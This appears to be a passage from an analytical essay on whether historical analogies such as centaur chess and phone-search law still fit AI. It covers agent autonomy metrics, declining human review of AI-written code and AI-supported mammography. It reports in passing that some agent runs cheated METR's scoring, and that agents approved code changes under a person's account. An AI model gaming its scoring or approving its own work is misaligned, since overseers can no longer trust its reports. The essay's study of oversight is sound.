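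Nickel's figures are the best direct evidence for when the human advantage was running out at that speed, and they suggest it was already small in early 2014. They also show a drawback of involving a person. Molina (2014), in *Ozymandia on the Importance of Blunders*, listed games in the same tournament that players had spoiled by slipping with the mouse or entering the wrong move. *What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?* describes an asymmetry in which a person working with a far stronger engine has few chances to improve its choice but still has plenty to make it worse.

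In correspondence chess, where players may take days or weeks over a move, the human advantage lasted longer. Edwards (2023), *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess*, describes how it ended. In 2017 Jon Edwards beat the reigning Russian champion with a new twelfth move that he had prepared. He believed that people and engines had both missed it because it appeared to lose a piece. Engines that use neural networks then became much stronger. Edwards won the world title with two more wins than losses, and one of those wins came from an opponent's clerical error. In 1996 he had won an event with a margin of nine. By 2023, he writes, strong tournaments were regularly ending without a single win.

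Draw rates support the same conclusion. Glickman (2025), in *Rating competitors in games with strength-dependent tie probabilities*, reports that about 95 per cent of correspondence games between top-rated players end in a draw, largely because both sides use strong engines. Nickel (2025), in *Not all draws are the same*, puts the figure at around 98 per cent in many tournaments. Whatever one person adds is therefore rarely enough to beat another person with similar software. People may still add something, since almost nobody in these events lets the engine play alone for comparison. Shoresh (2024), in *Modeling the Centaur*, found that simulated pairs, made of a program that imitates human play and a strong engine, could in principle do better than either alone.

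The evidence therefore gives three dates: before 2013 for games of a minute or less, around 2014 for games of an hour or two, and between 2017 and 2023 for games played over months. Anyone who measured the human contribution only in correspondence chess would have missed the first two dates.

The skills that mattered changed as well. Krakowski et al. (2023) followed 112 players across ordinary, centaur and engine tournaments up to 2017. In ordinary games, a player whose rating was one standard deviation higher was about 22 percentage points more likely to win. In centaur games, a player's chess rating had almost no connection with winning, although stronger players lost slightly less often. People could still gain an edge, but by choosing and tuning the engines rather than by being good at chess.

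Meanwhile, the lesson spread to business. Silberzahn (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence*, warned managers that their next competitor would be a human who works better with a machine than they do. O'Nolan has since applied the centaur idea to "vibe coding", in which people write software by describing what they want to an AI. By 2018 the advantage measured at tournament speeds was about four years out of date. That doesn't refute Silberzahn's advice, because running a company is much less well defined than chess, but the freestyle results support it only if people add something in business that they no longer add in chess.

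A person with a 2005 chess engine might well still beat the same engine playing alone. In that sense the original result still holds, and the mistake was applying it to later engines. But for anyone whose target was chess computers in general, the shared fact stopped being true.

### Police searches of phones

American courts are a harder test, because lawyers on the losing side have good reason to attack an analogy that no longer fits. The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids unreasonable searches, and police normally need a warrant. In *United States v. Robinson* (1973), an officer arrested a man for driving with a revoked licence, searched him, and found heroin in a crumpled cigarette packet. The Supreme Court held that a lawful arrest by itself justifies searching the person, whether or not the officer expects to find a weapon or evidence.

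For decades police applied the rule to whatever people had in their pockets, and eventually to phones. A federal appeals court accepted a phone search under the rule in 2007, as did California's highest court in 2011, but Ohio's highest court refused to in 2009. In *Riley v. California* (2014), the Supreme Court unanimously required a warrant. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that equating a search of a phone's data with a search of other objects was like equating a horse ride with a flight to the moon. He noted that data on a phone can't injure an officer, and that the best-selling smartphone could hold 16 gigabytes, or by his account millions of pages of text.

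By 2014, the contents of a person's pocket could reveal much more than before. Roberts noted that smartphones like the one police took from Riley had been unheard of ten years earlier and that most American adults now owned one. The fact behind the old rule therefore lapsed gradually, roughly between 2007, when Apple released the first iPhone, and 2014. The first measurable signs were storage capacity and ownership, and both were public well before the ruling. Courts that allowed phone searches in the meantime were relying on a fact that still held, that the object was on the arrested person. If that was the shared fact, the contents of the phone were an undercutting defeater, a reason to doubt that the fact still justified a search. If the shared fact was that people carry little private information, it had lapsed.

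A second rule, from *Smith v. Maryland* (1979), lasted longer. The police had a telephone company record the numbers a suspect dialled. The Court held that this was not a search, because people have no legitimate expectation of privacy in information they voluntarily give to third parties (rule quoted in Reason's *The Supreme Court's Next Big Fourth Amendment Case*, 2026). The government argued by analogy that it could also obtain the location records that phone companies keep. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), investigators had collected 12,898 location points for one man over 127 days, about 100 a day, and the Court held that obtaining such records was a search.

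The phone company held the records in both cases, so that part of the analogy held. But a caller chooses to give the company the number dialed, whereas a phone logs its location whenever it is on. *Every Phone Leaves a Trail* (2026), a law firm's summary, reports that the Court stressed how revealing the data were and how central phones had become to daily life. The first measurable sign that the analogy was expiring was the number of location records a phone company held on each customer. The records in *Carpenter* dated from 2010 and 2011, about seven years before the ruling.

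*Carpenter* left the *Smith* rule in place for other records, and the government kept using it. After a man robbed a Virginia credit union in 2019, police obtained a warrant requiring Google to supply location data for phones near the scene. As Reason reports, the government argued in 2026 that the suspect, Okello Chatrie, had voluntarily allowed Google to collect the data, and that the records covered only a short time. The Supreme Court rejected the argument that June in *Chatrie v. United States* (2026). According to NC Criminal Law's *Supreme Court Rules that a Geofence Warrant Is a Search* (2026), *Carpenter* had left open whether a few hours of data from a company other than a phone carrier were also protected. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that the vote was six to three, with Justice Elena Kagan writing that people don't give up their privacy merely by using a phone in the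 ordinary way. The government was still relying on *Smith*, a case about dialled phone numbers, 47 years after it was decided, and Justice Samuel Alito still thought that Chatrie had no expectation of privacy in the data.

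## Is AI still used as a tool that people direct step by step?

How much phones could store, and how many people owned one, showed that the old rule on police searches was losing its basis. Anyone can test whether AI is still like a tool in a similar way, by looking at what users do while the system works.

AI is like a tool if a person starts each task, gives instructions along the way, and decides what happens to the result. Someone who asks a chatbot for a paragraph, asks for a shorter version, and pastes it into a letter does all three. But a person can do some of these things without the others. A programmer who assigns an agent forty bugs on Friday evening and chooses among its fixes on Monday starts the task and decides what happens to the result, but gives no instructions in between. Someone whose assistant answers incoming mail unprompted may do none of the three.

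### Degrees of autonomy

In *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) grade systems on five levels by how much of a program's behaviour the language model controls. The table applies these levels to an invented example, a shop's complaints inbox.

| Level | What the model controls | What people control | In the complaints inbox |
|---|---|---|---|
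| Simple processor | Only its own text | The whole program | Summarises each complaint |
| Router | Which path the program takes | How each step works | Sends complaints to refunds or repairs |
| Tool call | Which tool to use, with what inputs | What functions the program performs | Looks up the customer's order |
| Multi-step agent | Which functions to use, when, and whether to go on | What functions exist | Looks things up and writes to the customer until the case is closed |
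| Fully autonomous agent | New code, which it writes and runs | Nothing | Writes and runs a program that issues refunds |

Mitchell and colleagues oppose building fully autonomous agents because the risks to people grow as users give up control. Their scale describes how developers build the software, which isn't quite the same as how closely anyone supervises it. A coding agent writes and runs new code, so it may belong in the bottom row even if its user approves every command.

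Osmani's *Agentic Autonomy Levels* adds a scale that comes closer to describing supervision. At the low end, a person works with one agent. In the middle, several agents work at once, each on its own copy of the code. At the high end, software takes jobs from a backlog or a schedule, and the person steps in only when something fails. Claude Code and Codex, the coding agents of Anthropic and OpenAI, already have features for scheduled and background work, so a user who relies on those features no longer starts each task.

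### What METR's time horizon measures

The best-known measure of how much a model could do without direction is the task time horizon. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, introduced it in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), and METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the current procedure. METR pays skilled professionals to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity as fast as they can. It takes the geometric mean of the successful attempts as the length of the task, or an expert's estimate where it has no reliable times. An AI agent then attempts each task six times. Reviewers look for runs that cheated the scoring, and METR fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the length of the task. One way to write that curve is

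P(t) = 1 / [1 + (t/h)^β]

where t is the time a skilled person needs, h is the 50 per cent time horizon, and β sets how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. When t equals h, P is one half. The 80 per cent horizon is the length at which P is 0.8, which works out at h × (1/4)^(1/β). Suppose h is 12 hours and β is 1. The 80 per cent horizon is then 3 hours, and the model would succeed 98 per cent of the time only on tasks of about 15 minutes.

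In a January note on the limitations of its time-horizon measure, METR (2026) warned that a 50 per cent horizon of some number of hours doesn't mean people can delegate every shorter task. Some tasks are worth automating only if the AI succeeds at least 98 per cent of the time, because failures are costly and hard to spot. Doubling the horizon also doesn't double the amount of automation. An AI that needs half as many interventions will probably fail in more complicated ways, so each intervention takes longer.

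The horizon measures how difficult a task is, not how long the AI runs. When agents complete a task, they usually do so several times faster than people. Their success also varies among tasks of similar length. GPT-5, which METR added in August 2025, had a 50 per cent horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

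### The latest values

Horizons have lengthened quickly since then. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives about five hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and about 12 hours for Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later. Cotra, who works at METR, had forecast in January that the best model would reach about 24 hours by the end of 2026, but by March thought that much too conservative. The estimate for Opus 4.6 is very uncertain, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours, because the model could already do nearly everything in the test suite. In May METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and warned that it could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

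METR's original paper found that the 50 per cent horizon doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025. Growth has been faster since 2023. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* lists METR's fitted doubling time, as of October 2026, as 129 days, with an interval of 104 to 158. At that rate the horizon grows about sevenfold in a year, compared with about 3.3-fold when it doubles every seven months.

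The growth rate is more certain than any single time horizon. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) recalculated the results while allowing for uncertainty in the human completion times. The doubling time never changed by more than 10 per cent, but a systematic error in those times could make the horizons 2.3 times longer or shorter. METR may also have hired stronger people for the harder tasks, which could affect the doubling time, but the data did not allow ErnestScribbler to test this.

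Other problems concern the tasks. METR (2026) noted in March that its suite had only about 230 tasks, none longer than 30 hours, and that the choice of tasks mattered more than any choice in the analysis. Metavert also reports that on tasks of more than eight hours, reviewers judged at least 16 per cent of the runs scored as successes illegitimate. Difficulty also doesn't rise evenly with task length. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, refitted the results for 26 AI systems with a more flexible curve and found that tasks of 2 minutes and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

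METR has since added much longer and more open-ended tasks, and Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) used them to test public models in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of MIT Technology Review's coverage, some abilities are still improving exponentially, but models are weaker at work that calls for judgment. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful. Even there, the best models had moved from "clearly below the bar" to "borderline above the bar" in a year.

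### How long people let agents run

The time horizon describes what a model could do in tests, where nobody interrupts it and nothing is at stake. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) instead studied how people use Claude Code. Its basic unit is the turn. Jellyfish Research's *AI Agent Autonomy*, a separate study of Claude Code, defines a turn as the work done between one human input and the next.

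Anthropic found that the median turn lasted about 45 seconds and hardly changed between October 2025 and January 2026, while the longest turn in a thousand grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes. Someone who takes 100 turns a day would see a turn that long about once in two working weeks. Long turns make up a larger share of running time than of turns, since one 45-minute turn runs as long as 60 median ones.

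The longest turns lengthened smoothly and did not jump when a new model came out. Anthropic concluded that models could already handle more autonomy than people gave them, and called the difference a deployment overhang. METR's figures support this conclusion only loosely. Its five hours for Opus 4.5 is the time a person would need, which, as Anthropic pointed out, isn't comparable with the minutes an agent runs. If users were giving models less autonomy than they could handle, the amount of direction could fall quickly without any advance in AI.

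Experienced users of Claude Code have largely moved from approving each step to letting it work and stepping in when they want something different. By default, it asks for permission before each action, but users can let it approve its own actions instead. Anthropic found that new users did so in about 20 per cent of sessions, and those with 750 sessions or more in over 40 per cent. People with about ten sessions interrupted Claude in 5 per cent of turns, against around 9 per cent for more experienced users. Some of the difference may arise because people who dislike delegating give up the tool before their 750th session.

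Heavy users are therefore less likely to approve every step, but they are not directing the work any less. Anthropic later used about 400,000 interactive sessions, held by 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026, to examine whether people without coding experience can direct an agent through complex technical work. By then, Claude Code users were spending an average of 20 hours a week with it.

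### How much work people hand over whole

Outside coding, the main evidence is the Anthropic Economic Index, a series of reports on how people use Claude. The share of conversations in which users delegated a complete task rose from 27 to 39 per cent during 2025. This includes modest delegation, such as asking for a translation of a letter and accepting the first answer. That user still started the task and will decide what to do with the letter.

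Extending that rise in a straight line to late 2026 would be unreliable because Anthropic has changed how it measures use. In its January index report, on use in November 2025, Anthropic (2026) began to measure separately how much autonomy users gave Claude, along with task complexity and whether Claude succeeded. The June report by Anthropic (2026) changed the sampling again. It also separates conversations with Claude from traffic through the API, which other companies' software uses to call the model directly. A program may send thousands of API requests without anyone typing them, so figures for conversations are a poor guide to API use.

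### Agents that start tasks themselves

Consumer AI products have begun to start tasks without being asked. OpenAI launched Dots, its personal agents, in September 2026 for its more expensive plans, and on 2 December opened them to subscribers paying $20 a month. Fortune reported in *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse...* (2026) that Dots can browse the web, send email and make purchases on their own initiative, through accounts the user connects. CNA's *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy* (2026) quotes Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, as saying that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up accounts for Muse, Meta's competing agent, in a month and a half.

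When an agent sends an email or buys a ticket unprompted, the result takes effect without anyone deciding what to do with it. The owner gave general permission by connecting the accounts but didn't request that specific action. However, the number of accounts doesn't show how often these agents act unprompted, and many owners may use them much like chatbots.

The table sets out who does what in each kind of use, as far as the evidence goes.

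| Use | Who starts the task | Who gives instructions along the way | Who decides what happens to the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | The user | The user | The user |
| Coding agent, typical turn | The user | The user, often within a minute | The user |
| Coding agent, longest turns | The user | Nobody, unless the user interrupts | The user |
| Scheduled or background agents | A schedule or a queue | A person, when something fails | Depends on the set-up |
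| Personal agents with connected accounts | The user or the agent | The user, if they choose to | The agent, when it sends or buys something |

The comparison with a tool still holds for chat and everyday coding, which involve far more people than the longest coding runs do. It holds only partly for long coding runs and fails for agents that act unprompted. A forecast that depends on people directing AI needs to specify which of these uses it covers. The field data are also limited, because both Claude Code studies cover interactive sessions at one company and their newest data is from April 2026, before the release of much stronger models.

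### Inside the AI companies

The companies that build AI are probably the heaviest users of agents, but outsiders know the least about how they use them. OpenAI has published the most about its use. In September, its *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Researchers were using agents throughout the day, often several at once. People still set the priorities, judged which results to pursue, and decided whether to deploy a system. *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'* (Kahn, 2026) reported the company's estimate that agents did three days of work for every day its researchers did.

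By that account, people at OpenAI still start the work and decide on its outcome, but direct much less of the work in between. OpenAI's own success rates help to explain why people haven't handed over more. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that agents completed 46 per cent of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help. They succeeded in 79 per cent of checks on training runs but failed at 75 per cent of complex coding tasks for inference, the running of trained models.

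*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) uses OpenAI's November data, and similar data from Google, to argue that METR's chart gives a misleading picture of real work. Extending the chart to September's best models gives a horizon of 26.7 hours at 80 per cent success. Naam calculates that this is 133 times OpenAI's internal figure and 177 times Google's, which implies horizons of about 12 and 9 minutes. These fit with OpenAI's 46 per cent if reliability falls slowly as tasks get longer. Critics object that Naam's extension of the chart depends on a separate index of AI ability, and that some of the real tasks may have been impossible, which would make the agents look worse than they are. The size of the gap is therefore uncertain, but the estimate would have to be wrong by a very large factor for there to be no gap.

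Another objection to Naam is that Anthropic may be far ahead of both companies, though outsiders can't determine whether it is. In October, METR used unusual access to Anthropic's internal data to examine how much AI was speeding up research there. Newsroom America reports that METR found AI might be doubling the pace of progress. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. METR could publish its overall conclusions about risk, but readers can't see how closely Anthropic's researchers direct their agents.

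## Do people still check what AI produces?

People can still check an AI's work after they stop directing it step by step. For example, someone who ignores an agent all weekend can read the result before using it. Finding out whether people do this requires separate evidence.

### Sign-off, coverage and detection

A formal sign-off records that somebody approved an output, but it doesn't guarantee effective review. *Who Approved This?* (Manji, 2026) describes an example at Bashi AI, a London startup whose software analyses borrowers for credit funds. From 3 October 2026, the startup's settings on the code-hosting site GitHub required someone other than the author to approve each change. All 263 changes that people or their agents merged into the main code over the next two weeks had such an approval, but for 71 of them (27 per cent) the only approval came from an AI agent using Manji's account.

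Manji made some of the decisions personally and left others to the agents, but kept no record of which were which. GitHub showed them all as ordinary approvals by Manji. An approval is therefore poor evidence of review wherever agents can use people's accounts, though one firm with three engineers doesn't show how common the practice is.

Effective review has two measurable parts. Coverage is the share of output that people look at, and detection is the share of errors they find in what they look at. If N is the number of outputs, e the share that are faulty, c coverage and d detection, the number of faulty outputs that escape is

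N × e × (1 − c × d)

A hypothetical team makes 1,000 software changes a month, 5 per cent of them faulty. Reviewers read 900 of the changes and catch 60 per cent of the faulty ones they read. They therefore read 45 of the 50 faulty changes, catch 27 and miss 23 in total. The team then adopts AI agents and makes 10,000 changes a month, but the reviewers still have time to read only 900. If the fault and catch rates stay the same, they again catch 27 faulty changes but now miss 473 out of 500.

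| Illustrative case | Faulty changes | Faulty changes read | Caught | Escaped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 changes, 900 reviews | 50 | 45 | 27 | 23 |
| 10,000 changes, 900 reviews | 500 | 45 | 27 | 473 |
| The same, but reviewers catch every fault they read | 500 | 45 | 45 | 455 |
| 10,000 changes, 900 reviews, one-tenth the fault rate | 50 | 4.5 | 2.7 | 47 |

In this example, review coverage has fallen from 90 per cent to 9 without anyone deciding to stop reviewing. The same people do the same number of reviews with the same care, but there are ten times as many changes. Better reviewing would hardly help, because most of the faulty changes never reach a reviewer. Better agents would help more. But even with a tenth of the fault rate, which would make each change safer than it was at the start, twice as many faults would escape.

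There are few real figures on how often errors introduced by AI escape human review. In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) define an "oversight gap" as the difference between how much oversight a process needs and how much it gets. They consider the rate of escaped errors unclear and suggest that AI companies look back at past work to find it, but they expect this to take more effort than the other measures of oversight they propose. Most studies therefore measure either how much AI output people review or how well reviewers detect errors.

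### How much AI-written code people read

The best public records of how much AI output people check come from software. Programmers usually propose a change as a "pull request", which others can read and comment on before someone merges it into the main code.

Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, counted reviews of 33,596 pull requests that AI agents had opened in well-known public projects. About 61 per cent had no recorded review, 23 per cent had reviews only from AI, and 16 per cent had a review from at least one person. In projects that had pull requests from both agents and people, a person reviewed about 30 per cent of the agents' and 31 per cent of the people's. The reviews differed more in content. About a quarter of people's comments on agents' pull requests were instructions to an AI, such as to fix a failed test, compared with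 under 2 per cent on human-written ones.

Human review may have become more common since then. In *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026) tracked public projects and found that in mid-2025, more than half of the agent-written pull requests that were merged had received no human review. By early 2026 that share had fallen towards 14 per cent, the usual rate for human-written pull requests.

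Agarwal and colleagues found that agents' code gets more independent review than people's if the developer who set the agent to work counts as an independent reviewer, and less if that developer counts as the author. That developer was the only person who examined the code in 40 per cent of agents' pull requests, while the equivalent figure for human-written ones was about 22 per cent. For the comparison with past technologies, the developer's own check should count, because a weaver who inspects the cloth from her own loom is checking its output. But public records rarely show how carefully developers read what their own agents wrote. *On Autopilot?* (2026) reports that 79 per cent of the merged pull requests that people had made with AI received no review or comment from anyone else, so if anyone checked those changes, it was probably the person who submitted them.

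Private companies publish much less. In a LeadDev survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders in the United States and Europe, 47 per cent said their organisations relied on AI coding agents to review the code those agents had written (Kerner, 2026, *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code*). Review capacity was the biggest bottleneck in delivering software for 45 per cent, and only 26 per cent were very confident that they understood AI-generated changes as well as human-written ones. CodeRabbit, which sells AI code review, sponsored the survey, so the figures are weaker evidence than the independent studies.

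A few firms have deliberately stopped having people review AI-written code. StrongDM, a security software company, announced in February 2026 that its agents write and test code until it meets a specification. McCarthy (2026), in *Software Factories And The Agentic Moment*, gives the rule as "Code must not be reviewed by humans". People at StrongDM still write the specifications and test scenarios, so whether errors get caught depends on how good those are. The developer Simon Willison (2026) linked this approach to Dan Shapiro's term "Dark Factory", which describes software development in which nobody even looks at the code. Stanford Law School's *Built by Agents, Tested by Agents, Trusted by Whom?* argues that existing regulation is not prepared for this change in who is responsible for what software does.

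### How well people catch AI's errors

*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) reports a laboratory experiment that measured detection directly. The researchers gave 36 people, most with intermediate Python programming skills, six short tasks to complete with a coding agent. In two of the six, the agent's code contained a fault that the supplied tests did not expose. The researchers had warned participants that the tests covered only basic functions, but people caught just 28 of 71 such faults, or 39 per cent. Using that rate in the first case of the invented example raises the number of escaped faults from 23 to 32.

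Participants seldom knew when they had missed a fault. In 34 of the 43 cases where they missed one, they rated their confidence in the finished code at four or five out of five. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they found the fault and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they didn't. Self-described beginners caught 17 per cent of the faults and advanced programmers caught 57 per cent, but experience with AI agents made no measurable difference.

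Visible failures make people more alert, though apparently not for long. Participants caught 12 of 24 hidden faults when the task immediately before had an obvious failure, but one of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. These are small numbers from short tasks, and a professional working on familiar code may do better. If the effect is real, more accurate agents would make their reviewers less alert, because obvious failures would be rarer.

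Records of professional work point in a similar direction but are harder to interpret. Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, studied 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten pull requests from AI agents, mostly in the first half of 2025. The share of reviews that approved the code rose from 30.1 per cent in the earlier half of each person's reviews to 36.8 per cent in the later half. Comments on specific lines fell by 22 per cent from the reviewers' first tenth of reviews to their last. Approval of human-written code in the same projects declined. Yu and colleagues think reviewers were getting used to approving agents' code, but they had no measure of its quality and couldn't rule out that it had improved.

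*Does Working with AI Agents Change How Developers Code, Test, and Review?* (Awan, 2026) compared 669 developers, before and after their projects adopted agents, with 228 developers in projects without agents. Reviews became faster, less detailed and more permissive in both groups, so Awan attributes the change to wider trends in software development. This suggests that agents are not responsible for much of the change. But if reviewers everywhere are becoming less thorough, they will catch fewer of AI's errors whatever the cause, so analogies that assume people check AI's work are still in doubt.

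Review time is a poor guide to how carefully people check code. *Habituation at the Gate* reports that the median wait for a review rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours, probably because pull requests spent longer in a queue, while comments became fewer. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that agents' pull requests were merged faster on average than people's, although pull requests from four of the five agents received more comments. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites Zhong and colleagues' analysis of 278,790 review conversations, which found that people went through 11.8 per cent more rounds of review for AI-generated code than for human-written code. The extra rounds could be due to closer scrutiny or worse code.

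AI reviewers can read everything, but they don't look for quite the same things as people do. According to *PROBE* (2026), coding agents mostly find local faults, such as wrong arithmetic or a mishandled zero, whereas the people who maintain software more often fix incomplete handling of inputs and errors in the parts other programs use. An AI panel judged about 85 per cent of the findings it examined to be valid, so AI review is useful. But nine models found similar kinds of bugs, and an AI reviewer that shares the habits of the model that wrote the code may miss the same faults.

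Human checking would matter less if agents were becoming dependable. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on 165 general assistant tasks and 26 customer service tasks, running each task five times. They score an agent's consistency on a task as (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs in which it succeeds. An agent that always succeeds or always fails scores 1, and one that succeeds four times in five scores 0.36. Over the 24 months, accuracy rose a great deal, but overall reliability improved only slightly.

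Rabanser and colleagues also asked the agents how confident they were in their answers. Recent models' stated confidence matches their success rates better, but on the general assistant tasks they have not become noticeably better at telling their own successes from their failures. When people check little of what AI produces, an obvious remedy is to have them read only the work the AI doubts, but this finding limits how well that would work. The team notes that coding assistants spread widely despite imperfect reliability because a person reviewed the output before it took effect. Stronger models have appeared since the tests and may be more consistent, but their consistency needs to be measured separately from how many tasks they can do.

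### Checks that people have replaced or redesigned

Checking doesn't always decline when people read less of what AI produces. Mathematicians can write a proof in Lean, a programming language in which a small core program verifies every logical step, so a faulty step gets through only if that program has a bug. Because a computer does the checking, it can keep up with AI that produces hundreds of proofs. Computer scientist Lance Fortnow (2026) reported in *The Exponential Time Refutation* that OpenAI provided a Lean proof when it announced in October 2026 that its AI had refuted a well-known conjecture about the difficulty of logic problems.

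Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs, catches errors in a proof without anyone having to read it. A person still has to confirm that the formal statement means what they think it does, because Lean will accept a valid proof of the wrong theorem. That usually takes far less reading than the proof would. The method is harder to apply to ordinary software. A computer can prove that a program meets an exact specification, but few firms have written one for everything their software should do.

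A machine can check a proof that nobody understands. The programme committee of STOC, a leading conference on theoretical computer science, says in *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* (2026) that AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. The organisers have therefore changed their rules for 2027, and every submission now needs a video in which an author explains the work. Nobody may submit more than five papers, and submissions are public and carry their authors' names. Authors and reviewers may both use AI.

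The conference's public list showed 1,665 submissions in November 2026, up from about 800 for each of the previous two editions. The video requirement suits that growth because every paper has an author to explain it, whereas the number of expert reviewers doesn't grow with the number of papers. But the requirement tests whether an author understands the argument, and an author can understand and clearly explain an argument that contains a mistake.

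### The Swedish mammography trial

The most thorough test of a redesigned check comes from breast cancer screening in Sweden, where two radiologists normally read each mammogram. The MASAI trial randomly assigned 105,934 women either to that procedure or to one in which AI helped decide how many radiologists read each mammogram.

In *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, by Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, an AI gave each breast-screening examination a risk score from 1 to 10, with about a tenth of examinations at each score. One radiologist read those scoring 1 to 9, and two read those scoring 10. Radiologists could see the score from the start. For scores of 8 to 10, they could also see the AI's marks on suspicious areas, but only after reading the images without them. Only radiologists with more than two years' experience in breast imaging could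 read alone. Radiologists were to recall women in the riskiest 1 per cent for further tests unless the AI's alarm was obviously false.

Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025), in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer*, reported the cancers found at screening and the workload. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, followed the screened women for up to two years to count interval cancers, those diagnosed between a screening that missed them and the next one.

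| Result | AI-supported reading | Two radiologists without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women screened | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of cancers that screening found | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer whom screening correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |

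With AI, radiologists did 44 per cent fewer readings (about 1.15 per woman instead of 2.07) and found a larger share of the cancers. The difference in interval cancers could be due to chance, since its confidence interval runs from 35 per cent fewer to 18 per cent more. The upper end is just below the 20 per cent increase that the researchers had set in advance as the limit for calling the new procedure no worse.

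The trial reduced human reading, but at least one radiologist still read every ordinary examination, so it doesn't support letting AI clear low-risk women by itself. All the reading took place at one centre, with one make of mammography machine and one version of the AI. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports similar gains from routine screening elsewhere. In Denmark, detection rose from 7.0 to 8.2 cancers per 1,000 screens while reading work fell by a third. In a German study of 463,094 women, detection was 6.7 per 1,000 with AI and 5.7 without. Neither study randomly assigned women to AI, so they are weaker evidence than the Swedish trial.

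Screening programmes can measure detection because missed cancers are usually discovered later, and Sweden records them in a cancer registry. The last women joined the MASAI trial in December 2022, but its results on interval cancers did not appear until January 2026. A firm that replaces its coding agent every few months could not finish a trial that long before the next replacement.

### The European duty of human oversight

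Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to design "high-risk" AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use, according to the European Commission's *Article 14* page. The people overseeing a system must be able to monitor it, interpret its output and override it, and they must be aware of the danger of relying on it too much. The oversight measures should be in proportion to the system's risks, its autonomy and the setting in which it is used.

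The duty does not apply yet. It was due to begin in August 2026 for most high-risk uses, but an amendment that year postponed it. According to the copy of *Article 14* on the website AI Act Documents, it applies from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as hiring, credit scoring and policing, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by the EU safety laws listed in Annex I, such as lifts and toys. Most of the coding agents discussed above would fall outside it, because writing ordinary software is not a high-risk use under the Act.

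Article 14 requires that people be able to intervene but sets no general minimum for how much output they must read or how many errors they must find. It comes closest to requiring a check of every output for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other bodily features. At least two competent people must confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for policing and border control. *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, published by the privacy professionals' association IAPP, says oversight works only if the person has enough "AI literacy, training and authority" to recognise when something is wrong. Awareness alone may achieve little. Dissanayake and colleagues told their participants that the tests were incomplete, but most hidden faults still got through.

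## Is adoption by organisations still slow?

A firm that has not worked out who will check an AI system's output has good reason to adopt the system slowly. AI is also supposed to share slow adoption with past technologies, and the forecast that AI will take decades to change the economy depends on it. The standard evidence is the history of the electric motor, which economists know mainly from "The Dynamo and the Computer", a 1990 article by the economic historian Paul David. David wanted to explain why computers had not yet made businesses noticeably more productive.

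### Why electric factories took forty years

Light bulbs were available by 1879, and New York and London had generating stations by 1881, according to History News Network. But David's figures in Faster, Please!'s *The Dynamo, the Computer, and ChatGPT* show that at the turn of the century only 3 per cent of homes had electric lighting, and electric motors supplied less than 5 per cent of the power that drove factory machinery. David estimated that motors took roughly two more decades to supply half of that power.

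The delay came from the way steam had shaped the factory. A steam-powered plant had one huge engine, and belts carried its power to every machine at the same speed. Owners therefore stacked the floors around the engine and arranged the work to suit the belts. Many of the first owners to electrify replaced the engine with one large motor and kept the belts, which saved little. The larger gains came when each machine had its own motor, because a factory could then spread over a single floor with its machines in the order the work required. That usually meant a new building, and most owners already had one that worked.

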